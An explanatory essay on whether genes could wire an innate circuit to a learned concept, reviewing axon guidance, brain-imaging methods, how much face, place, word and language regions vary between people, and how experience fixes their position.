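# How learned concepts are encoded differently in each brain, and what that means for innate circuits

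## What a gene-built circuit would need in order to recognise a learned concept

A concept is stored knowledge of a thing that lets a person recognise it in different forms. A person's concept of their sister, for example, covers her face, her voice, her written name and the thought of her when she is away. The person had to learn all of it, because nothing in a newborn's brain describes this particular woman. The brain stores such knowledge largely in the connections between its neurons, which change with experience. Genes also shape these connections, starting before the brain has had much experience. An animal that treats its sister differently from a stranger when sharing food or choosing a mate may well leave more descendants. Could genes therefore have built a circuit that fires whenever the sister comes to mind?

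### How genes wire a brain

In a very small nervous system, genes can fix nearly every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), and the wiring is largely the same from worm to worm within an inbred strain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated that human genes cannot do the same. Specifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes log₂(100 billion), or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of some 100 trillion synapses would take 3.7 quadrillion bits. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides at two bits each, or 6 billion bits, which is too few by a factor of roughly 600,000 even if every nucleotide encoded wiring. The worm's connections would take under 60,000 bits by the same calculation. Zador concludes that the genome of a large-brained animal must encode rules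 for growing connections rather than a list of them. Such rules can still produce complex behaviour. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of the spider, which spins a web with little or no learning.

A genome is too small to list every synapse in the brain, but it has ample room for the handful that a connection to one concept might involve. Genome size therefore doesn't settle whether genes could build a circuit that recognises a learned concept such as "sister". That depends on how a growth rule could single out the neurons where the connection should end.

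Rules of growth work through molecules. As a brain develops, its neurons switch on different sets of genes and become different cell types, with different proteins on their surfaces. Each growing axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) has a growth cone at its tip, which responds to molecules that attract or repel it. *Neuronal guidance genes in health and diseases* (Yuasa-Kawada, Kinoshita-Kawada and colleagues, 2022) reviews the main families of these molecules and the receptors that detect them. The same molecule can have opposite effects on different axons. Netrin, for example, attracts an axon that carries the receptor DCC but repels one that also carries UNC5. This lets a fairly small number of genes send many kinds of axon to many destinations.

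Gradients of molecules can also specify position. The usual example is the projection from the eye to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and body toward things seen. Axons from the temple side of the retina carry much more of a receptor called EphA than axons from the nose side. In the colliculus, ephrin-A, a molecule that repels axons carrying EphA, increases from front to back. The temple-side axons therefore settle near the front and the nose-side axons continue to the back, so neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the colliculus.

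This first map is coarse. Axons overshoot and put out stray branches, and activity helps to trim them. Before a mouse opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous firing sweep across its retina. According to *Interactions between Guidance Cues and Neuronal Activity*, these waves reinforce the correct neighbour relations where the axons end. Yuasa-Kawada and colleagues cite a deletion experiment in which the map failed to form properly only when the animals lacked both the ephrin-As and the waves. An innate circuit, then, is one whose connections are set by genes and development and which works without having learned its task, but its precision may still depend on this kind of activity.

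The neurobiologist Roger Sperry speculated that nerve cells carry chemical "identification tags" that, in many regions, distinguish almost every individual neuron. In *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) redirected a connection in the fruit fly by changing the levels of five surface proteins. The fly has about 50 types of smell neuron, and each type connects to its own type of partner in the brain. One type detects a male pheromone and discourages males from courting each other. When the researchers raised two of the proteins and lowered three in that type alone, nearly all its axons moved to a new partner, in a pathway that promotes courtship. The rewired males directed far more courtship displays at normal males than they received from them. Leaving out any one of the five changes made the switch less complete, so the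 choice of partner depends on the combination of proteins.

Such rules can produce a whole detector. Dombrovski, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation*, studied LPLC2, a set of about 100 neurons on each side of the fly's brain. Each responds to a dark shape expanding in its own patch of the visual field, as an approaching predator would. These neurons connect to the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a rapid escape jump. Those whose patches lie high in the visual field carry more of a surface protein that binds to a partner protein on the giant fibre, and they form more synapses with the giant fibre. So flies make more of the fastest take-offs when the threat comes from above. Flies don't have to learn what a predator is for this to work, because an expanding shadow makes much the same pattern on every fly's eye, whereas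 no fixed pattern on the retina distinguishes a person's own sister from other people's.

### The hypothalamus, the brainstem and the cortex

In mammals, many of the best-studied innate circuits lie in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, deep structures involved in hunger, mating, attack and escape. *From Reductionism Toward Integration*, a review of research on social behaviour, describes experiments on one small part of the rodent hypothalamus. Activating its neurons made the animal attack whatever it was with, even an inanimate object, and silencing them reduced its attacks on intruders. Another review, *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, describes genetically defined cell types that promote the care of infants, and others linked to attacks on them. Stimulating a given spot in the hypothalamus evokes predictable behaviour, but *Recent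 advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* notes that changing the intensity can often evoke a different behaviour from the same spot.

These deep regions are also rich in cell types. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, grouped about 4.4 million cell nuclei into 4,998 clusters by the genes active in them. Nearly all the clusters were neurons. Diversity was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and the lower brainstem. For 93% of the clusters, a small set of genes, typically three, was enough to define the type. An essay in the magazine Asterisk takes this as a sign that much of evolution's innovation went into the parts of the brain that supply built-in goals and rewards. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because a count of cell types gives some idea of how many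 molecular labels growing axons can use but doesn't show what the resulting circuits do.

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns much of its content, but how much order it has beforehand is disputed. The Asterisk essay, which sets out a theory by the researcher Steve Byrnes, compares the cortex at the start of life to an artificial neural network before training. Zador gives innate structure a larger role. In his account, genes build a scaffold and experience fills it. He notes that infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but each person has to learn particular faces. He describes the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in similar terms. Young rats have "place cells", neurons that fire when the animal is at a certain spot, the first time they leave the nest, but new assignments of cells to spots form whenever the rat enters a new environment. On both accounts,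 the concept of the sister is part of the content that experience supplies. They differ over how much the scaffold determines where that content ends up and what form it takes.

### What a hardwired pointer would have to do

A *code* is the pattern of activity across neurons that stands for a thing or concept. When the sister comes to mind, some neurons fire strongly, some weakly and many not at all. A *readout* is a downstream neuron or circuit that takes a weighted sum of other neurons' activity and responds to the result. If x₁ is the activity of the first neuron and w₁ the strength of its connection to the readout, and so on up to the nth neuron, then the readout responds when

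w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

where θ is a threshold. To recognise the sister, a readout needs weights that bring the sum above θ when she comes to mind and keep it below θ for the brother, the neighbour and everyone else.

A readout can learn such weights once the code has formed. A *hardwired pointer* would be a gene-specified connection or circuit that responds to one particular learned concept in every normal member of the species. Genes would have to set its weights correctly in each of those individuals before the individual's code had formed.

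Suppose four neurons in Anna's brain encode her sister as (1, 0, 1, 0) and her brother as (0, 1, 0, 1), while in Ben's brain the two codes are reversed. If both are born with a readout that has weights (1, 0, 1, 0) and a threshold of 1, Anna's responds to her sister, for whom the sum is 2, and not to her brother, for whom it is 0. Ben's responds to his brother and not to his sister. Ben knows his siblings as well as Anna knows hers, and a readout that learned its weights would work equally well for him. Whether real brains differ in this way is an empirical question, although some theorists have argued on general grounds that no genome could specify connections that pick out a particular learned concept.

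A hardwired pointer needs the concept to be stored in a predictable place, because the pointer's axon grows before the concept exists. If one person's knowledge of their sister were stored mainly in the temporal lobe and another person's mainly in the frontal lobe, no single route would reach it in both.

The circuit needs a *predictable code* within that place. Reaching the right patch of cortex is of little use if the same patch also responds to the brother and several hundred acquaintances. The circuit has to connect preferentially to the neurons that will later fire for the sister, and growth rules can pick those out only by something they already share, such as a cell type, a surface protein or a position in a gradient.

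The circuit also needs a code that *stays the same over time*. Wiring from early life would still have to match the code decades later, when the sister has aged and perhaps changed her name, and the person has met thousands of other people. If the set of neurons that fire for her slowly changed, a readout that kept learning could follow the change, but a fixed one could not.

Predictability is a matter of degree. The place where a concept is encoded might be predictable to within a centimetre even if the code there is quite arbitrary, or the code might follow a rule for some kinds of concept but not others.

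### Three scales and two ways of measuring

How similar two brains look depends on the scale of comparison. The three scales that matter are regions (centimetres across), fine patterns of activity within a region (millimetres), and single neurons (cell bodies about a hundredth of a millimetre across).

Functional MRI covers both regions and fine patterns. It needs no surgery, so researchers can use it to compare large numbers of healthy volunteers across the whole brain. It detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. Active neurons prompt nearby vessels to deliver more blood, and the resulting change in oxygen peaks about four to five seconds after the event, as *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* explains. According to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, the signal mainly reflects the input that reaches a group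 of neurons, and less directly their output. The smallest volume the scanner measures, called a voxel, is usually a few millimetres across.

A voxel is tiny compared with a brain, but it contains thousands of neurons. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, a study of monkeys, gives a figure of 16,000 to 24,000 neurons for a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres. At that density, a voxel three millimetres on a side holds over 400,000. If 4,000 of them responded to the sister and a different 4,000, scattered among the rest, responded to the brother, the voxel would give much the same signal for both. Functional MRI cannot show how many neurons are firing, and according to *The Brain from Within*, it may also miss small clusters of active neurons in an otherwise quiet area.

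Each voxel averages the activity of many neurons, and no two brains have quite the same size and folds. This hardly matters for identifying regions, since a patch of cortex a centimetre or two across that prefers one kind of thing will stand out anyway. It matters a good deal when researchers compare fine patterns, meaning which voxels in a region respond strongly and which weakly. A mismatch between two people may mean that their codes differ, or only that the researchers could not line up the anatomy exactly. Even when the patterns match, different neurons could be active inside the matching voxels.

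Recording single neurons requires electrodes inside the brain, which people receive only as part of medical treatment. Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, describe one well-established method. Surgeons implant depth electrodes in patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, to find where the seizures begin. They choose the sites solely on clinical grounds. They pass a bundle of eight recording wires, each 0.04 millimetres thick, through the hollow shaft of an electrode, and these wires pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons. Darcher and colleagues showed a full-length film to 29 such patients and recorded 2,286 "units", between 30 and 137 in each patient. Nearly half of these were multi-units, meaning that a wire had picked up several neurons whose spikes the researchers could not separate.

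Recordings like these can show that one neuron fires for a certain face and not for others, which no scanner can do, but they can't show how many unrecorded neurons do the same or where else in the brain those neurons are. Researchers also can't return to the same neuron in a second patient, as fly researchers can return to the same cell type in every fly. Denser probes called Neuropixels sample more neurons, but their use in people is still rare and brief. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* reports recordings from eight patients, whose surgeons placed the probes during operations in tissue they were about to remove. Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, tried the probes in six patients in the United Kingdom, when published human recordings with them had come from only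 a few American centres.

How similar are a concept's location and neural code among people who share it, at each of these scales and over the years? Are they similar enough for genes to connect a circuit to that concept before the brain has learned it?

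## Where face, place, word and language regions lie in different people

People's brains have much in common at the scale of centimetres. In nearly every adult who can see and read, one patch on the underside of the brain responds more to faces than to other things, another to places and a third to written words. These patches are called *category-selective regions*. A further set of regions, mostly on the left side, responds to language, whether heard or read. If genes could send an axon towards a learned concept, these regions would be the obvious destinations, so it matters how closely their positions agree from one person to the next.

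### Finding a region in one person

Researchers find these regions with a short scan called a functional localizer. A volunteer looks at alternating blocks of different kinds of picture, and the analysis compares each voxel's average response to each kind. Pyles, Verstynen and colleagues (2013), in *Explicating the Face Perception Network with White Matter Connectivity*, alternated 16-second blocks of faces with blocks of everyday objects. Their volunteers pressed a button whenever a picture repeated, which kept them attentive. Objects also have edges, colours and shapes, so subtracting the response to objects removes much of the response that any picture would evoke and shows which voxels respond more to faces.

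The language localizer works the same way. In the version that Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022) used most often, volunteers read sentences in some blocks and strings of made-up words in others, one word at a time, at 450 milliseconds a word. Both involve looking at letters, but only the sentences have word meanings and grammar. Two runs of about six minutes each are enough to map one person.

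A region found this way has no sharp edge, because preference for faces fades gradually across the cortex. Researchers decide how strong the preference must be to count. Some use a fixed statistical threshold and others take the top 5% or 10% of voxels, so region sizes are not strictly comparable between studies.

To compare people, researchers warp each brain to fit a standard template. Older studies then averaged everyone's activity at each voxel. Suppose ten people each have a face region one centimetre across, but the centres are scattered over two centimetres. The average shows a wide area of weak activity, with no spot as active as the face region is in any one person. If each person also has a body region next to the face region, the two averaged regions will overlap, suggesting a mixed area that nobody has. Lipkin and colleagues point out that a given voxel of the template belongs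 to the language network in some people and to a quite different network in others.

A *probabilistic atlas* avoids this by reversing the order of the steps. Researchers first find the region in each person, then calculate the share of people whose region includes each voxel of the template. A value of 0.6 means that the voxel lies inside the region in six out of ten people. The atlas therefore shows how much the region's location varies between people, which an average hides.

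### Face regions in 2,106 hemispheres

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, mapped face regions in 1,053 adults aged 22 to 37, using data from the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain scans. During the scans, the volunteers did a memory task with blocks of faces, places, tools and body parts. In each of the 2,106 hemispheres, the researchers outlined by hand the parts of the fusiform gyrus, a long ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe, that responded more to faces than to the other categories. One person drew the outlines, a second checked them and a neuroanatomist settled the final version.

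Every hemisphere had at least one face region. In 68.76% of hemispheres there were two separated by other cortex, and in 26.69% there were two that touched. Just under 5% had only one, although textbooks usually describe a single "fusiform face area". Where there were two, their most face-selective points were an average of 2.27 centimetres apart, measured along the folded surface of the cortex. Separate regions had an average gap of 0.59 centimetres between their edges, and the cortex in that gap responded most to bodies.

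Chen and colleagues suspect that the touching regions are also separate, and that the scanner blurs them together because the blood-oxygen signal spreads beyond the active neurons. The front and rear regions differed in thickness and other measurements about as much in hemispheres where they touch as in those with a visible gap. A group map made from the same collection of scans shows only one long strip.

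The number of regions a study finds depends on its methods. Zhen, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying interindividual variability and asymmetry of face-selective regions*, scanned 202 students in Beijing and found one cluster along the rear and middle of the fusiform gyrus in most of them. They used larger voxels, smoothed the data and showed film clips rather than still pictures. Willbrand, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Gyral crowns contribute to the cortical infrastructure of human face processing*, found two regions in 82% of the 50 hemispheres of their comparison group, compared with 95% in the study by Chen and colleagues. The higher figure may be near the upper limit, since the threshold was lenient and the people drawing the outlines followed published criteria for two regions. But all three studies found face-selective cortex on the fusiform gyrus in nearly everyone.

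### A groove that marks the place

The template is a poor guide to where a person's face regions lie, and the folds of that person's brain are a better one. A small groove called the mid-fusiform sulcus runs lengthwise along the fusiform gyrus. The front face region sits beside the groove's front tip, and the rear one sits near its back end and spreads sideways. According to *Sulcal morphology of ventral temporal cortex is shared between humans and other hominoids*, finding the front tip is enough to identify a patch of face-selective cortex. *Spatial tuning of face part representations within face-selective areas* describes the groove as predicting the coordinates of both regions, the front one better than the rear.

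Chen and colleagues report that the groove's length ranges from under 3 millimetres to 7 centimetres. If the two regions lie at opposite ends of the groove, they should be further apart in people with a longer one, which would explain some of the scatter in the atlases. Chen and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but had not yet tested it. The evidence is also partly circular, because researchers use the groove to decide which face region is which.

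The groove also appears to follow a border between areas with different cell structure. *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex* reports a check of this in brains from 88 scanning sessions with infants and adults. The researchers took the borders from ten adult brains studied after death and used alignment software to map them onto each scanned brain. Two raters then checked by hand whether the groove marked those borders. It did in all but five infants' right hemispheres and one adult's left. This test is weaker than examining each person's own cells, which nobody can do in a living brain, but it suggests that the face regions keep a fairly steady position relative to the surrounding tissue, even when their position in the skull shifts.

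Larger anatomical divisions are much less useful for locating these regions. Zhen and colleagues compared the main fusiform face region with a standard anatomical atlas. On average, only about 53% of the region's volume fell within the best-fitting anatomical area, and this share varied widely between people.

### How much the regions overlap

Zhen and colleagues mapped six face regions on each side of the brain, including some outside the fusiform gyrus. The table gives the share of the 202 students in whom they found each region, its average volume, and the largest share of students who had that region at any one voxel.

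| Face region | Found in (right / left) | Mean volume in cm³ (right / left) | Overlap at best voxel (right / left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital, at the back of the brain | 94% / 84% | 4.9 / 3.2 | 52% / 32% |
| Fusiform, rear and middle | 98% / 93% | 3.7 / 2.4 | 64% / 44% |
| Fusiform, front | 56% / 53% | 1.9 / 1.2 | 27% / 24% |
| Superior temporal sulcus, rearmost | 84% / 69% | 4.1 / 2.4 | 35% / 27% |
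| Superior temporal sulcus, rear | over 99% / 95% | 8.4 / 5.5 | 74% / 43% |
| Superior temporal sulcus, front | 95% / 87% | 4.9 / 3.8 | 47% / 33% |

No voxel belonged to the same face region in all 202 people. The rear and middle fusiform region on the right, which is closest to the usual idea of a face area, appeared in 98% of people, but even the voxel most often inside it was inside it in only 64%. The position of its most active point had a standard deviation of 4 millimetres from side to side, 6 from front to back and 5 from top to bottom, so a typical person's most active point was about 9 millimetres from the average position. Size varied even more. For most of the regions, the standard deviation of the volume was at least two-thirds of the average volume, whereas the volume of the whole neocortex varies by only about a tenth.

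Two people can differ by more than this. In a study of five volunteers by Pyles and colleagues, the centres of two volunteers' left mid-fusiform face regions were 2 centimetres apart in standard coordinates.

Some of this scatter comes from the alignment of the brains rather than from the brains themselves. Rosenke, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex*, lined up 19 people's brains in two ways. One method warped the whole volume of each brain to fit a template and the other matched the folds of the cortical surface. Matching the folds gave better agreement for most regions. They measured agreement with the Dice coefficient, which for two regions A and B is

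2 × (area shared by A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

Rosenke and colleagues predicted each volunteer's regions from a group map of all the other volunteers. They scored the overlap between predicted and actual regions from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. Two regions of equal size that share half their area score 0.5. With the brains' folds aligned, the best scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.60, depending on the region.

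These scores understate how well regions agree across people, for two reasons. First, a shift of a few millimetres reduces overlap far more for a small region than for a large one, and the scores did rise steeply with the size of the region (a correlation of about 0.84). Second, a region doesn't overlap perfectly with itself when the same person repeats the scan. Maps from separate runs in one person scored between 0.4 and 0.77 even at a lenient threshold. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (Blauch, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) directly compared overlap within and between people in about 55 young adults. For most kinds of region, two halves of one person's data overlapped fairly well, and different people's data overlapped much less. The differences between people are therefore real, but smaller than the raw overlap scores suggest.

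**Places.** The parahippocampal place area lies along the collateral sulcus, a groove nearer the midline than the face regions. It is one of the most consistent category-selective regions. Rosenke and colleagues found it in all 19 of their volunteers' right hemispheres and 18 of the left, and its centre was in a consistent position across people after they had aligned the brains' folds. *Parsing rooms*, which compared pictures of room interiors with pictures of faces, reports an average volume of 0.67 cubic centimetres on the left and 0.78 on the right, with standard deviations of about a third of those averages. These volumes are much smaller than those Zhen and colleagues give for faces, but the threshold was also far stricter. Like the fusiform face area, the place area seems to have two parts. *Preferential signal pathways during the perception and imagery of familiar scenes* describes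 a consistent division into a front and a rear focus in maps from 44 people. Rosenke and colleagues could identify a second place region, on the upper surface towards the back of the brain, in only 13 of their 19 volunteers.

The visual word form area lies near the occipitotemporal sulcus, on the outer side of the face regions, and usually in the left hemisphere. Using made-up words and numbers, Rosenke and colleagues found it in 16 of 19 left hemispheres but only 5 right ones. They also found a second region for written characters, further back, in 11 left hemispheres and one right. These character regions had the lowest overlap scores of any in the atlas. In *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space*, almost every volunteer had three separate word-selective clusters on the underside of the left hemisphere. The general layout was much the same across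 people, but three people lacked the front cluster, and one of those three also lacked the rear one.

**Language.** The language network is far larger, covering parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes, and also responds when people listen. Lipkin and colleagues mapped it in 806 adults for *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*. In each person, they marked the 10% of voxels whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to the control condition. They then calculated the percentage of people in whom each voxel of the template was marked. If the marked voxels fell at random, this would be about 10% for every voxel. The highest percentage in the left hemisphere was 82%, or 90% when the researchers aligned the cortical surfaces instead of the volumes. In the right hemisphere, it was 64%, or 80% by surface.

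That good agreement is partly due to size, since large areas are hard to miss. Within the usual language areas, the median person had 1,908 voxels above a fixed threshold on the left, or roughly 15 cubic centimetres, and 495 on the right, or about 4. The middle half of the group ranged from about 10 to 21 cubic centimetres on the left. The details vary much as they do for faces. *The Extended Language Network* reports language-selective patches in 20 of the 72 areas of one standard anatomical atlas when researchers pick out the most responsive voxels in each person separately. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*, with maps from more than 9,900 people, describes the brain's large networks in general as similarly located in everyone but very different in layout.

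### Unusual layouts

Some people's maps differ by more than a shift of a centimetre. In a minority the language network is stronger on the right. Blauch and colleagues cite several studies in which the word region of such people also tends to be on the right, as one would expect if it forms where it can connect easily to language areas. They measured sidedness in their own volunteers with an index

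(L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the total selectivity in the left and right hemispheres, so that +1 means entirely left and −1 entirely right. All the volunteers were right-handed, and two of them nevertheless scored below −0.4 for written text. The main analysis left these two out. Among the others, people whose text responses on the underside of the brain leaned further left also had text responses that leaned further left in the frontal and temporal language areas. Each person's index was very stable between one half of the scans and the other.

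Blauch and colleagues found no sign that a strongly left-sided word region pushes the face region to the right. Such a trade-off might be expected, since the two regions lie close together and both need detail from the centre of gaze. The side of a person's word region therefore allows a fair guess about their language network, but reveals little about their face region.

A hardwired pointer that always grew to the left hemisphere would miss the main language areas of people whose language is on the right. These people understand language normally, so the rest of their brain evidently doesn't need the language network's output to come from the left.

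According to research that Blauch and colleagues review, people who never learned to read have no word-selective region. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and most people could not read until the last few centuries, so evolution has had too little time to produce a dedicated reading area. Yet readers develop a word-selective region in roughly the same place from person to person. A predictable location is therefore not by itself evidence that genes specify what a region represents.

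Face regions are occasionally missing too. Willbrand and colleagues scanned 22 people with developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces that is not caused by injury. In two of them, the researchers could not identify a face region on the left fusiform gyrus. Most of the group had the usual layout, though, and the proportions of hemispheres with one and two face regions did not differ reliably from those in the comparison group. Their front face region was smaller on average than the comparison group's. Having a face region in the normal place is evidently not enough to recognise faces normally.

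### Specialised regions or widespread patterns

All of these maps show where a category evokes its strongest response. Researchers have long disputed whether the brain keeps its information about the category in the same place.

Since her group named the fusiform face area in 1997, Nancy Kanwisher has done the most to develop the modular view that the face region is specialised for perceiving faces. The region's presence in practically every brain supports this view. So does electrical stimulation, which changes the tissue's activity instead of only recording it. Chen and colleagues cite work in which stimulating the rear region distorted the appearance of faces in particular, while stimulating the front region made it difficult for patients to name faces. These effects would be hard to explain if the region were only one of many parts of a general system for recognising objects.

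The distributed view goes back to an experiment published in 2001 by James Haxby and colleagues. They showed volunteers faces, houses, cats and several kinds of small object, and divided each person's scans in half. For each category, they compared the pattern of activity across many voxels in one half with the patterns for all the categories in the other. The pattern for shoes in one half, for example, usually matched the pattern for shoes in the other half better than it matched the pattern for bottles. This still held after they removed the voxels that responded most strongly to the category in question. Areas outside the face region therefore carried information about faces, and the face region's weaker responses carried information about other things.

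A computer can read a pattern that the brain doesn't use, but there is some evidence that these broad patterns matter for behaviour. Blauch and colleagues describe work in which people found it harder to deal with several objects at once when the objects' categories evoked similar patterns. Faces and objects interfered with each other more than faces and scenes did.

The two views are less opposed than they once seemed. A patch of cortex can be especially important for faces and still respond in a graded, informative way to chairs, and Blauch and colleagues regard widespread information as compatible with local specialisation. The stimulation results are strong evidence that the face regions have a special role, and the pattern results are equally strong evidence that information about faces and other categories crosses those regions' borders.

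The disagreement affects what connections a hardwired pointer would need. If face knowledge were confined to the face region, an axon that reached the region could access everything it needed. If that knowledge is spread over several centimetres of cortex, a readout connected to one patch receives only part of the pattern, and one that sampled the whole area would need correct weights at many more places.

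### What the address specifies

The template predicts the location of a face region to within about a centimetre. An axon that grew to the best point in the right fusiform gyrus would arrive inside the main face region in 64% of people. On the left, it would do so in fewer than half. Even where a face region usually lies, much of the tissue may respond more to something else. When Rosenke and colleagues used their atlas to predict face regions in people it had not included, between 52% and 72% of the voxels responded most to faces, depending on the region. Most of the others responded most to bodies or written characters.

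Growing axons could follow a molecular boundary that shifts along with the region, in which case development might guide them more accurately than any atlas could. The mid-fusiform groove makes this plausible, because it suggests that the face regions keep to particular borders in the tissue. A centimetre is therefore how closely researchers can predict the location from outside, and the limit for a growing axon may be smaller.

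The limit on content is harder to overcome. Localizers have found regions for faces, bodies, places, written words and language, areas that respond more strongly to tools, and a few others. These are all for broad categories, not for individuals such as the sister. The face regions respond to everyone's face, and the word region responds to every written name. The right fusiform face region in the atlas of Zhen and colleagues averages 3.7 cubic centimetres, enough for tens of millions of neurons, and its location doesn't show which of them will respond to her.

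## What fixes the position of these regions during development

The word region shows that a learned category can get a predictable position without a gene for that category. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: the cortex has maps of the visual field from birth, it has early long-range connections that favour some uses over others, and its cell structure varies gradually from place to place. All three features could exist before learning begins and be similar in everyone.

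### Maps of the visual field

In the visual areas at the back of the brain, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. Further forward these maps become less exact, but a gradient remains from cortex that responds best to the centre of gaze to cortex that responds best to the periphery. Face regions lie towards the central end and place regions towards the peripheral end. This fits how people use their eyes, since they look straight at a face, whereas a room fills the whole view. Rafael Malach and colleagues suggested that the gradient comes first and that the region for each category develops where its images usually arrive. Abbasi, Duncan and Rajimehr (2020) make a similar suggestion about the word region in *Genetic influence is linked to cortical morphology in category-selective areas*. Genes probably don't produce its preference for words, but they might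 make the same cortex prefer the centre of gaze.

The gradient exists at birth, at least in monkeys. To map it, researchers usually have an animal stare at one point while a flickering ring grows or shrinks around it, which newborns can't do. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* describes an indirect method, in which researchers measured which parts of the cortex were active at the same times as which parts of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Cortex that is active at the same times as the central part of V1 probably represents the centre of gaze too. The researchers mapped two of the monkeys in the usual way after the age of 18 months, and the newborn estimates differed from these later maps by 2.2 degrees on average, about the width of a thumb at arm's length.

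### Monkeys that never saw a face

If a face region forms because images of faces keep arriving at one part of the map, an animal that never sees a face should not develop a face region. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested this by raising three macaques by hand. The staff wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could hear and smell them. The three had toys, and people played with the monkeys several times a day. Four control monkeys grew up among other monkeys. The deprived monkeys saw faces only in pictures during later tests, which took at most two hours a week and used mostly other images.

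By 200 days of age, the control monkeys had four or five of these small face-selective regions, called face patches in monkeys, along a deep groove in the temporal lobe. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no preference for faces, in that groove or anywhere else. Arcaro and colleagues measured how consistent the pattern of face preference was between scans, excluding voxels that preferred objects, and found a correlation of 0.72 in the control monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones. The deprived monkeys had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their maps of the visual field were normal. Their hand-selective areas were larger on average than those of the control monkeys, at 311 voxels against 202.

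In photographs of both faces and hands, the control monkeys looked more at the faces and the deprived monkeys more at the hands. The control monkeys' interest in faces began before their face patches appeared. Arcaro and colleagues therefore propose that infants learn that faces matter and look straight at them. This repeatedly activates the cortex that represents the centre of gaze, and neurons there that respond to similar features strengthen their connections and cluster. The patch ends up in the same place in every monkey because they all have the same map and similar viewing habits, so no inherited template of a face is necessary.

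The deprived monkeys may have been born with a face region that withered from disuse. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found a face region at birth or a genetic marker for one, and that a theory is almost impossible to refute if it can explain any missing region as withered. But their experiment can't rule out withering, and it involved only three deprived monkeys. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review from the same group, these monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys began to see faces, so the necessary experience may have to come early. Even if an innate preference exists, it cannot maintain a face region without that experience.

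### New regions for symbols and Pokémon

Experience can also create regions for things that no monkey or human evolved to recognise. Srihasam, Vincent and Livingstone (2014), in *Novel domain formation reveals proto-architecture in inferotemporal cortex*, trained seven young macaques on sets of 26 symbols. One set consisted of letters and digits, another of blocky patterns like Tetris pieces, and a third of cartoon faces. The monkeys chose between two symbols on a touchscreen in their cage and received between 0 and 25 drops of liquid, depending on which symbol they chose. They took six to eight months to learn a set.

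Before training, no monkey had a region that preferred any of the sets to similar shapes. Afterwards, each monkey had a patch for each set it had learned. The cartoon-face patch usually lay just below the monkey's ordinary face patches, the letter patch below that, and the block patch lowest of all. Whether a monkey learned the letters or the blocks first made no noticeable difference to the positions. The side of the brain was less predictable, with the letter patch appearing in both hemispheres in two monkeys, only on the right in three and only on the left in one.

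The monkeys had seen all three sets at the same size and in the same way, so a simple centre-to-periphery rule can't explain why the patches separated. But the sets differed in shape. The cartoon faces were full of curves, the blocks had none, and the letters were a mixture. Srihasam and colleagues found that cortex that favours the centre of gaze also tends to respond more strongly to curved patterns, and cortex that favours the periphery to straight ones. The visual-field map may therefore come with a rough map of shape. On average, the patches followed both the centre-to-periphery and curvature gradients in the expected order, although individual monkeys were less consistent for curvature. Age also mattered. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, monkeys that received the letter training as adults developed no patch.

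*Novel childhood experience suggests eccentricity drives organization of human visual cortex*, by Gomez, Barnett and Grill-Spector, reports a similar test in people, using brain scans of adults who had played the video game Pokémon intensively as children. There were 11 of these players, including two of the researchers, according to Than's *Stanford researchers identify brain region activated by Pokémon characters*. Doing well in the game required telling hundreds of small, similar characters apart. They had all played on the same handheld device, with its small square screen at roughly arm's length, so the characters always appeared near the centre of gaze.

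In each of these players, part of the same fold, the occipitotemporal sulcus, responded more to Pokémon than to other pictures. People who had not played as children had no such region. In a summary for TheScienceBreaker, the researchers say that the same cortex in non-players responded mostly to animals and words. They compared several possible explanations for the region's location, including how curved, how large and how animal-like the characters were. Only the position of the images on the retina predicted the location correctly.

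Janini and Konkle (2019), in *A Pokémon-sized window into the human brain*, call this evidence indirect. A direct test would require raising two groups of children with two kinds of object, each seen at a different size, and it would be hard to get ethical approval for that. Janini and Konkle also cite the three symbol sets as a sign that shape helps determine position.

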